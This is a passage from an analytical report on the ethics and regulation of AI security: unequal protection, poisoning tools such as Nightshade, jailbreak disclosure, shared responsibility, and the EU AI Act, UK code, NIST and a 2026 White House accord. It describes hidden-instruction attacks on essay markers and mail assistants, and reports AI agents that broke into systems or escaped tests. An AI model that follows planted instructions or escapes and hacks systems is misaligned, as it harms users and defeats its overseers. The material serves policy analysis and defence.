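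Other safeguards reduce access. A model that refuses every question about hacking is harder to misuse, but it also refuses the people who defend computer networks. Once such drawbacks are counted, the third premise is false for some safeguards, though not all. For example, sending a confirmation code to the email address already on file would have stopped the Instagram thieves' method with almost no inconvenience to anyone else.

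Companies also argue that security slows innovation. Anderson agrees that a company can rationally release a product early and fix it later when the first to attract many users tends to win the market. But the people who suffer from the unfinished version don't share the profits. A company that delays alone may lose customers to a less careful rival, which is a good argument for common rules but not for making customers bear the risk. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues rated competition between AI developers among the most severe of the 24 risks, partly because it can lead to the release of unsafe systems.

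### Unequal protection

A safeguard can protect some people better than others. Han Xu and colleagues (2021) found that adversarial training left an image classifier with 67% accuracy under attack on pictures of cars but only 17% on pictures of cats. A similar gap between groups of people would be unjust, and language models have had one. In 2023, Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues found that GPT-4 complied with harmful requests far more often in languages such as Zulu than in English. Both results show that such gaps can occur, but they are too old to show how large the gaps are in current models.

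Some defences also disadvantage minorities. Differential privacy reduces accuracy most for rare cases, and AI-text detectors have misclassified writing by non-native English speakers as AI-generated more often than writing by native speakers.

An average can hide such differences. Suppose an assistant has 9,000 users who write in English and 1,000 who write in Zulu, and attackers harm 2% of the first group and 10% of the second each year. The average is 2.8%. The company can afford only one of two improvements. The first would lower the English rate to 1% and protect 90 people. The second would lower the Zulu rate to 2% and protect 80. The first would prevent more harm in total. *The Disaggregated Hand Formula* recommends comparing individuals instead, which favours the second, because each Zulu speaker's risk would fall by eight percentage points and each English speaker's by only one.

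The second improvement seems fairer, since it leaves both groups with the same risk and results in only ten more victims than the first. If it protected only five Zulu speakers, the choice would be harder to defend. In either case, the company needs to measure attack rates for each group, or it won't know it is making this choice.

If a defence protects some groups better than others, that is a reason to spend the next part of the security budget on the people it protects least. The inequality does not justify abandoning the defence, because removing it would make the groups more equal only by making some people worse off.

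### When protection means surveillance

Monitoring can reveal an attack, but it also exposes private conversations to the company. *agent-risk* notes that detailed records of an agent's actions can contain user data, and gives conditions under which records trimmed for privacy are still enough for its risk assessment. For example, a company investigating a leak might need to know that the assistant sent a file to an unknown address, but not what the user's other messages said.

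The privacy objection to monitoring is strongest when another safeguard would work equally well. For example, a company can protect users by removing an unnecessary permission, without reading anything they write. Where monitoring is necessary, its effect on users still counts against it. The company should limit what it records, who can see it and how long it keeps it, because preventing theft is a poor reason to keep all of a user's mail.

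### Attackers with a good cause

So far the attackers have been thieves or vandals. Albert and colleagues point out that a face-recognition system can't tell whether a person in a mask is a protester or a bank robber, so a defence against one works against the other. They give examples of how attacks could serve good purposes:

- Membership inference could show that a company had used someone's photograph to train a face-recognition model, which might help that person take it to court.
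- Adversarial changes could let photographers publish pictures of a protest without helping the police to identify the people in them.
- Extracting information from a bank's model might be one of the few ways to find out whether it uses race or gender to decide who gets credit.

Albert and colleagues also describe a hypothetical case in which defences lead to more surveillance. Protesters wear masks, so the state adopts software that recognises partly covered faces. The protesters try clothing with adversarial patterns, and later special glasses. The state then switches to identifying people by their irises or the way they walk. Researchers had already described the techniques used at each step.

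This is a problem for any claim that all AI systems deserve protection. The argument at the start of this section supports a narrower duty, because its premises concern people whom a system exposes to attack. When police use face recognition to suppress a peaceful protest, the system itself endangers the protesters, and making it harder to fool protects the police operation rather than the people it wrongs. The right response is the argument's other option, which is not to deploy the system.

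Albert and colleagues advise vendors to investigate how customers will use a system and to refuse to help harden it where human rights are at risk. They concede that such voluntary measures have had limited success in preventing abuses by the spyware industry. Their proposal also has drawbacks, since vendors can misjudge customers, and criminals can also exploit a system left vulnerable for the sake of protesters.

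Artists have used similar attacks to protect their work. Ben Zhao's team at the University of Chicago developed Glaze, which makes small changes to a picture so that a model trained on it learns the wrong style. The team's later program, Nightshade, is a poisoning attack. It alters pictures so that a model trained on enough of them learns false associations and may, for example, produce a cat when someone asks for a dog. Its developers want to make training on unlicensed pictures more expensive, so that companies have a reason to pay artists.

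Glaze is easier to justify than Nightshade. An artist who uses Glaze changes only her own pictures and stops others from imitating her. Nightshade can also affect people who did nothing wrong, such as a customer who gets a poor picture or a researcher who collected the images in good faith. This harm is small in an image generator, and a developer can avoid it by training only on pictures whose artists have agreed. Poisoning a medical dataset to make the same protest would be indefensible, because patients could be hurt.

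Whether an attack is justified therefore depends not only on the attacker's intentions but also on whether they are resisting a real wrong, whether a less harmful method would work, and who else could suffer. The attack may also fail. In 2025 researchers presented LightShed, a tool that detects such protection in pictures and removes it, so artists who rely on it may be less safe than they think.

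### Should researchers publish attacks?

Researchers who find a new attack have to decide how much to reveal. The case for publishing is that defenders can't fix or test for weaknesses they don't know about. For instance, Athalye and colleagues' attacks exposed defences that would otherwise have given their users false confidence. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) adds that the code for most jailbreaks is already public, and that developers can train models on known jailbreaks to make them more resistant. The researchers shared their results with leading AI companies before publishing a collection of jailbreaks.

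The argument against publishing attacks is that they also help people who couldn't have devised them. *ADVERSA* (2026) describes the general strategies that got past commercial models, such as presenting a request as academic work, but omits the exact prompts. It argues that the wording would help attackers without adding much to the research, and offers the material to other researchers on request. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) withholds solutions for specific software flaws until disclosure is complete, but acknowledges that this limits other researchers' ability to repeat the experiments.

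When researchers should publish an attack depends largely on whether anyone can fix the weakness. Aim Security reported EchoLeak to Microsoft and published the details only after Microsoft had fixed it, so customers gained from the fix and attackers learned little that still worked. Developers have no comparable fix for a model's general tendency to follow hidden instructions, and nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. In such cases, waiting for a complete fix could mean never publishing, which would leave buyers unaware of the risk.

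A reasonable compromise is to tell the affected companies first, publish the method and the measured success rate, and withhold ready-to-use attacks while they still work. Outside experts should be able to examine the withheld material, because otherwise a company or researcher could use safety as an excuse to hide weak results.

This compromise works only if companies accept reports. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no way for outsiders to report a security flaw. Only 18% mentioned AI security in their policies. The policies accepted reports of model extraction 90% of the time, prompt injection 71% and jailbreaks 27%. A company that offers no reporting channel, or refuses to consider the most common attacks, has a weak case for complaining when a researcher goes public.

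### Dividing responsibility

The developer of a model, the company that deploys it and the person who uses it can each prevent different attacks. *Who is Responsible for Adversarial Defense?* (2021) argues that everyone involved should share the work, including the engineers who run the surrounding computer systems. But people can use shared responsibility as an excuse to leave the work to others. Saeri and colleagues distinguish who can address a risk, who is obliged to, and whose failure to act would let the harm happen. The table applies these distinctions to the mail assistant.

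| Party | What this party should do | What others shouldn't expect of this party |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Test the model against adaptive attacks, publish the results and known limits, and accept reports of flaws | To know every company's files and permissions |
| Company that deploys the assistant | Limit its permissions, check risky actions, keep suitable records, and help people who suffer a loss | To retrain the model |
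| Dana, who uses it | Protect her account, give specific tasks, read important confirmation requests, and report anything odd | To spot white text or judge the model's security |
| Colleagues whose salaries are in the files | Nothing, beyond ordinary care with their own accounts | To prevent an attack on a system they don't use |

The deploying company bears the most responsibility in this case, because it decided to connect the model to both private files and mail from strangers. A developer that advertised the model as safe for that purpose, or hid poor test results, would bear much more than it otherwise does. Users also bear some responsibility when they knowingly choose a riskier setting, as *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* notes, but only if the company has explained the choice clearly.

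Users' precautions shouldn't excuse the company from taking a better one. Feldman and Kim give an example in which an accident has a 10% chance of causing a $1,000 loss. The injurer could prevent it entirely for $60, or the victim could halve the risk for $40. The total cost is $60 if only the injurer acts, and $90 if only the victim does, because an expected loss of $50 remains. But once the victim has spent the $40, the injurer's $60 precaution would save only $50, so the Hand test no longer requires it. A company could use the same reasoning to leave security to its customers, at a higher total cost.

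To avoid this, people should decide who can best prevent an attack before they ask what each party has already done. That party should also bear much of the loss if it fails to act, as the American banks bore much of the loss from cash-machine fraud. In the Instagram thefts, that party was Meta. Users could have turned on two-factor authentication, but only Meta could add the missing check for everyone at once.

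## Which safeguards do laws, standards and professional codes require?

An ethical duty to protect an AI system may or may not be enforceable, depending on the kind of rule that backs it. A regulator or court can punish a company that breaks a binding law. A customer can make a voluntary standard binding by writing it into a contract. A professional body can discipline only its own members for breaking its code. A company that breaks a public promise mostly risks its reputation.

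In the EU's AI Act, a provider is a company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and a deployer is an organisation that uses the system. The table starts with binding laws and ends with a company promise.

| Text | Duty | Who bears it | Attacks named | Force and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Make high-risk systems accurate, robust and secure | Providers | Data and model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks | Binding law, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
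| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Test models adversarially, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | None | Binding law, since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 as amended | Prevent systems from making sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | Providers | Ways around the safeguards | Binding law, since 2 December 2026 |
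| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 32 | Protect personal data in proportion to the risk | Organisations that hold or process the data | None specific to AI | Binding law, since May 2018 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Assess and reduce large-scale risks, report incidents | Companies that sign | Jailbreaks, harmful fine-tuning, theft of the model | Voluntary, July 2025 |
| UK code for AI cyber security, and the ETSI standard based on it | Follow 13 principles, from design to disposal | Developers, operators and data custodians | Data poisoning and indirect prompt injection, among others | Voluntary, January and April 2025 |
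| NIST's risk framework and attack taxonomy | Identify, measure and manage risks | Any organisation | All the main classes | Voluntary, 2023 and 2025 |
| OECD AI Principles | Keep AI robust, secure and safe | Governments, developers and operators | None | Non-binding, 2019, revised 2024 |
| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | Prevent and deal with vulnerability to attack | Mainly governments | None | Non-binding, November 2021 |
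| ACM Code of Ethics | Make robust security a primary consideration | Members of ACM | Misuse, modification and denial of service | Professional code, 2018 |
| White House accord | Set up internal controls, audits and board oversight | Six companies | None | Company promise, September 2026 |

### Article 15: high-risk systems

A system is high-risk under the AI Act if it is intended for a listed purpose, such as marking exams or screening job applicants, or is part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, a high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. Its provider must also state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use.

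Article 15 of the EU AI Act treats accidents and attacks separately. A system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example by having a backup. If it keeps learning after release, the provider must guard against feedback loops, in which biased outputs become new training data. The system must also withstand outsiders who try to change its behaviour. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The Act's explanatory recitals also mention membership inference.

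The words "where appropriate" let a provider leave out a defence that would do more harm than good. A hospital supplier might reasonably decide against adversarial training if it would cause more wrong diagnoses than attackers have. But the provider makes that judgement first. For most uses on the list, including education, it also assesses its own compliance, and no outside inspector has to approve the system before sale.

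Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't mention prompt injection or jailbreaks. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT made such attacks a common concern. The article's definition of adversarial examples, "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", probably covers hidden instructions, but no court can rule on this until the article applies.

An amendment reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) applies to high-risk systems that also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. These systems count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if they meet certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act. One condition is that the provider's declaration demonstrates the protection Article 15 requires, so the amendment reduces duplicate paperwork more than it reduces security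 work. It doesn't cover accuracy or robustness.

### Systems that aren't high-risk

Dana's mail assistant isn't on the high-risk list, so Article 15 wouldn't apply, but EU data protection law would protect her colleagues' salary data. Article 32 of the GDPR requires security measures that suit the risk, taking into account the state of the art, the cost of the measures, and how likely and severe the harm is. These are close to the factors in Judge Hand's test. The company would normally have 72 hours to report a leak to the regulator, unless the leak was unlikely to put anyone at risk.

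US state laws also require companies to report data breaches. The public knows that the Instagram thefts affected up to 20,225 people because Meta reported them to Maine. A general law about personal data therefore produced better evidence about this incident than any rule written for AI.

EU countries also have to apply a revised Product Liability Directive to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers pay for certain harm caused by defective products, including software, even if the manufacturers weren't careless. A manufacturer's liability isn't reduced when a third party, such as a hacker, also contributed to the harm. The directive covers injury, property damage and destroyed data, but not the mere exposure of a salary list. Someone harmed by such a leak would need to claim under the GDPR.

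### Article 55: the most capable models

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning they could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. *Recital 114* explains that providers must evaluate such a model, particularly before its first release, and carry out and document adversarial testing. They can use their own staff or independent testers, "as appropriate". They must also keep assessing the risks after release, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft or tampering.

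Adversarial testing under Article 55 is meant to find very serious harms. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the main ones: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear disasters, AI that escapes human control, hacking, large-scale manipulation of people, and damage to fundamental rights. A provider would have to test whether a jailbreak makes its model help with a biological weapon. It is less clear whether the provider would have to test for a hidden instruction that makes one company's assistant leak a file, although that attack is much easier to carry out.

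Companies can rely on the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's code of practice to comply with the duties for models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice*. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) adds that they can also choose another method.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commits its signatories to safeguards that hold up when someone tries to get around them, for instance by jailbreaking or fine-tuning the model. Signatories must bring in independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. They must also make an initial report of a serious incident within two days if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious security breach such as theft of the model, ten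 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm.

### A legal duty to resist jailbreaks

The EU's most direct rule about jailbreaks took effect on 2 December 2026. It bars providers from selling AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of an identifiable person without that person's consent. It also bars them from selling a system that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards if it foreseeably and repeatably produces such material without significant technical modification.

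The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that "adequate" safeguards must match the state of the art, account for foreseeable ways around them, and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce the chance of it. A provider whose image generator blocks a plain request but produces the material in response to a well-known rewording could therefore break the law. The Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, apply to banned practices.

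This is a demanding standard, but the words "sufficiently reduce" don't require a perfect defence, which nobody could provide. Providers must also correct misuse that they observe or others report. The rule is harder to apply to an open-weight model, because a user can retrain it to remove its safeguards. This retraining would probably count as a significant technical modification, for which the provider isn't responsible in the same way.

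### How the 2026 amendments changed the dates

The new ban is part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026. Article 15 would have started to apply to the systems on the high-risk list on 2 August 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems that are part of regulated products, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

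The Parliament and Council gave late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as reasons for the changes. The Act leaves much of the detail to standards bodies, so companies would have had to show an appropriate level of robustness before anyone had agreed how to measure it.

The amendments didn't delay Article 55, which has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, has had the power to impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

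### Why some educational uses are high-risk

The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* justifies strict rules for AI systems that mark students or decide admissions because these systems may shape a person's career and ability to earn a living. Badly designed systems may also repeat past discrimination. The high-risk label doesn't ban these systems, and the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 56* describes AI as important for good digital education.

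Four educational uses are on the list: deciding who gets a place, evaluating what students have learned, deciding what level of education suits them, and watching for cheating during tests. The Commission's examples show where the boundaries lie:

| System | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Proposes marks for work that counts towards a final grade | Yes | It affects the student's formal assessment |
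| Calculates the average of marks already given | No | It performs a narrow procedural task |
| Corrects a learner's mistakes in a language app used by choice | No | It doesn't lead to a qualification |
| Monitors students for cheating during an online exam | Yes | It watches for banned behaviour in a test |
| Checks homework for plagiarism | No | It doesn't monitor a test |

A marking system can be high-risk even if a teacher makes the final decision, because proposing a mark is enough.

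An AI-text detector used on homework is probably not high-risk either under the Commission's reasoning on plagiarism, although a false accusation can hurt a student as much as a wrong mark. A student might argue that a detector evaluates learning if its result lowers a mark. The boundaries could also change. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) describes the Commission's May guidelines on high-risk systems as drafts open for consultation until 23 June.

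### What should a university ask for?

Suppose a university buys a system that uses a language model to mark essays. The provider would have most of the technical duties. As the deployer, the university would have to follow the instructions, give trained staff the power to overrule the system, monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months and tell students about it. A public university would also have to assess the system's effects on people's fundamental rights before using it.

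The date of sale matters. If the provider puts the system on the market before 2 December 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design afterwards, the high-risk rules may never apply to it. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception, and their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. National law may decide whether a particular university counts as a public authority. A university that buys earlier should therefore put the protections into the contract. It could ask for:

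- the system's accuracy, with separate figures for groups such as non-native speakers, and the conditions in which it gets worse
- the results of attacks on the finished product, including keyword lists, hidden text and visible instructions to the model, by testers who knew its defences and could try many times
- the sources of the training essays and the underlying language model, and the provider's checks for poisoning
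- a list of who can see students' essays, and whether the provider will train on them
- logs that show how the system reached a mark, and a way for a teacher to change it
- a contact for reporting flaws, a deadline for telling the university about incidents, and a commitment to security updates
- the provider's declaration that the system complies with the Act

If the provider thinks its system is exempt, the university should ask for the reasons in writing. Article 6, reproduced in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, already requires a provider that relies on an exemption to document its assessment.

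The university can also run a simple test by submitting 20 essays twice, once as written and once with a hidden sentence asking for full marks. If any mark rises, the university should check whether marks also vary when the same essay is submitted twice unchanged. Even if no mark rises, up to about 14% of such attempts might still work, at 95% confidence, and a student could write a more effective sentence, so the provider's own testing still matters.

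Staff also need some training. The original Act required organisations to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy", but the 2026 amendments require them only to take measures to support it, not to guarantee a particular level. A university should at least warn its markers about hidden instructions.

### The UK code and the ETSI standard

The UK government published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* on 31 January 2025. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Government publishes new AI cyber security code of practice and implementation guide* (2025), the government thought AI needed a separate code from other software partly because of data poisoning and indirect prompt injection. The code therefore names indirect prompt injection, the attack most relevant to Dana's mail assistant. It isn't limited to high-risk uses, but it excludes academics who build systems only for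 research.

Lewis Silkin's *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025) describes 13 principles across five phases of a system's life. The first is to teach staff about attacks on AI, and the last is to dispose of data and models safely. Several safeguards in between would have helped in earlier examples. An AI system should have only the permissions it needs on other systems, which would limit what a hidden instruction could do. Organisations that let outsiders query a model should use controls such as rate limits, which slow model extraction. They should also treat a major update like a new model and repeat the security tests.

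The code is voluntary. Hunton's *UK publishes AI cyber security code of practice and implementation guide* reports that the government planned to submit it to ETSI, a European standards body, as the basis for a global standard, TS 104 223. ETSI published TS 104 223 in April 2025. DSIT (2025), the UK's technology department, promised to update the code to match it.

A company can show a customer that it follows the ETSI standard, but this doesn't create a legal presumption that it complies with the AI Act. Under the Act, only harmonised standards create that presumption. European standards bodies write these at the Commission's request, and the EU then lists them in its Official Journal.

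### NIST, OECD, UNESCO and ACM

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) helps organisations decide who is responsible for a system, identify its risks, measure them and act on them. It lists adversarial examples, data poisoning and theft of models or training data as common concerns. NIST's 2025 taxonomy describes the attacks and the limits of each defence. Neither is binding, but both are more useful to an engineer than most binding texts.

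The principles of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, are much more general. Under them, AI systems should work properly and safely in normal use, foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions. In 2024 the OECD added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. UNESCO's 193 member states adopted a recommendation in 2021 to prevent vulnerability to attack throughout a system's life. These texts show that governments agree on the aim, but a developer couldn't use them to decide whether a system is secure enough.

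The 2018 code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, places duties on individual computing professionals. They should protect systems against accidental and deliberate misuse and plan for monitoring, updates and reports of flaws. They should also avoid precautions that are confusing or get in the way of legitimate use, which would include an AI agent's requests for permission at every step. Under the code, if misuse or harm is predictable or unavoidable, the best option may be not to build the system. This goes further than most of the laws, but the worst penalty is loss of ACM membership, which is not required to write software.

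### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use.
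2. A team inside the company checks that those controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the whole arrangement.

The accord gives particular attention to models that break into computer systems on their own, as some had done during tests that year. It doesn't single out poisoning, prompt injection or privacy attacks, although controls against cybersecurity risks could cover them.

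The companies agreed to a timetable on 3 December. They will form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They are to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and they aim to hold a board committee meeting by then.

The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that it names neither a common auditor nor a single testing method. Each company could therefore choose an auditor and a test that suit it, and outsiders might find the results as hard to compare as the developers' own safety reports. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts this light approach with a presidential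 order from June that set up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine the most advanced models before release.

Some US states have gone further. In September 2025, California passed a law requiring the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report critical safety incidents to the state.

### Safeguards that most of the texts share

The texts differ in legal force but set out similar safeguards. The table compares the EU's rules for high-risk systems with the UK code and the White House accord.

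| Safeguard | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | UK code | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat assessment | Manage risks throughout the system's life | Model the threats, and repeat this after changes | Monitor cyber, biological and chemical risks |
| Testing before and after release | Test before sale, monitor afterwards | Test before release and after major updates | Monitor in training and use, with an outside audit |
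| Access limits | Prevent unauthorised changes | Give the system only necessary permissions, and control queries | Stop models entering other systems in unintended ways |
| Logging | Record events automatically | Record what the system and its users do | – |
| Human oversight | Let a trained person overrule or stop the system | Let people check the outputs | Have a board committee oversee the controls |
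| Incident reporting | Tell the authorities, usually within 15 days | Prepare a plan, and support affected users | Report to the board committee |
| Disclosure of limits | State accuracy and known risks in the instructions | Tell users about limits and likely failures | – |

The same term can mean different things in two columns. In the AI Act, for example, human oversight means that a teacher can reject the mark an AI system proposes. In the accord, it means that board members receive reports about a company's controls, though they may never see an individual decision.

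The other texts support much of this list. Under the ACM code, members should be honest about a system's limits and promptly tell people if a breach affects them. The OECD's principles include human oversight and enough records to trace how a system reached its output. Agreement on so many points is some evidence that the list is sensible, but the documents are not independent. The UK code cites NIST, for instance, and ETSI based its standard on the UK code.

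### Evidence of compliance

Nobody can yet measure compliance with Article 15, because it doesn't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The accord's deadlines haven't passed either. The best evidence on compliance so far concerns general-purpose models in the EU.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one group of requests concerned safety and security, including outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Another group went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published a summary of their training data or joined informal talks with the office. The missing summaries are weak evidence about security, though they aren't encouraging, because publishing a summary is much easier than securing a model. Some of the companies may also have had only older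 models, which have until 2027 to comply.

The AI Office probably sent the requests on 24 August. Mätzler gives that date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and his company represents some of the providers. Mondaq gives 29 August, a Saturday. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. A request for information comes before any formal proceedings, so receiving one doesn't mean that a company has broken the law.

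There is some evidence that companies report serious events. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about their models' break-ins before telling the public. The Commission later asked them for information about the incidents, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

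It is unclear whether the Act covers those break-ins. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raises the question of whether the Act applies to models that escape from a test, and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute its scope. One possible obstacle is that the Act generally exempts testing before a product goes on the market.

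The evidence for voluntary codes is weaker. In July 2025, Meta refused to sign the EU's code, and xAI signed only its Safety and Security chapter. Signing shows that a company accepts the commitments, but not that it keeps them. In the UK, DSIT's *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI* reports that 80% of 123 respondents supported the government's plan for a code and a global standard, but these respondents were self-selected.

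Under the UK code, organisations should publish a policy for reporting security flaws, but Piao and colleagues found that 36% of the AI vendors they studied had no reporting channel at all. Many of these vendors may never have agreed to follow the code. Still, a contact address takes little effort to set up, so the result suggests that publishing a voluntary code doesn't by itself change what companies do.

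### Does any text require a particular algorithm?

None of the texts in the first table requires a specific defence such as adversarial training, differential privacy or CaMeL. Article 15 makes the choice depend on the circumstances and the risks. The explanation of the new rule on sexual images mentions refusal training, guardrails on prompts and filters on outputs, but only as measures providers could use. NIST describes adversarial training and randomised smoothing along with their drawbacks, but doesn't tell anyone to adopt them.

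The amended AI Act comes closest to requiring a specific technique in its rules on sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health. A provider that uses this data to look for bias must protect it with state-of-the-art measures, "including pseudonymisation" (replacing names and other identifiers with codes), but the provider can choose the method.

Critics can fairly object that such general duties reward paperwork. If the law doesn't specify how much robustness is "appropriate", a company can find it easier to prove that it wrote a report than that its system is safe. Nolte and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, found legal and technical problems in Articles 15 and 55, and want their analysis to inform standards and benchmarks.

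A provider could satisfy a compliance checklist without showing that its system withstands strong attacks. Fraunhofer FOKUS's checklist, *Article 15*, includes a yes-or-no item on whether the organisation has completed and recorded tests of the system under difficult conditions. A provider could attack its image classifier with one weak method, record that the attack failed, and truthfully answer yes. The nine defences in Athalye and colleagues' 2018 study also came with test results, but most of them failed against better attacks.

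Others reply that detailed technical rules would become obsolete. If lawmakers had required one of the defences from that study, companies might still have to install it years after researchers had broken it. Even a list of attacks can become outdated, as Article 15's omission of prompt injection shows. A fixed rule that suits one system can also harm another.

Leaving the details to standards bodies avoids some of this, because they can revise a standard more easily than a parliament can amend a law. But the AI Act relied on this method, and late standards helped delay its high-risk rules by more than a year.

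A better compromise would specify the evidence companies must provide and let them choose the defence. A regulator could require outside testers who know how the defence works, a minimum number of attempts for each task, and publication of both the attackers' success rate and the system's performance on ordinary tasks. Such a rule would still be useful after researchers had broken today's defences, and a company couldn't satisfy it with a single weak test. The EU's rule on sexual images partly follows this approach by requiring that safeguards "demonstrably" work against foreseeable attempts to get around them, but it doesn't specify how a provider should demonstrate this.
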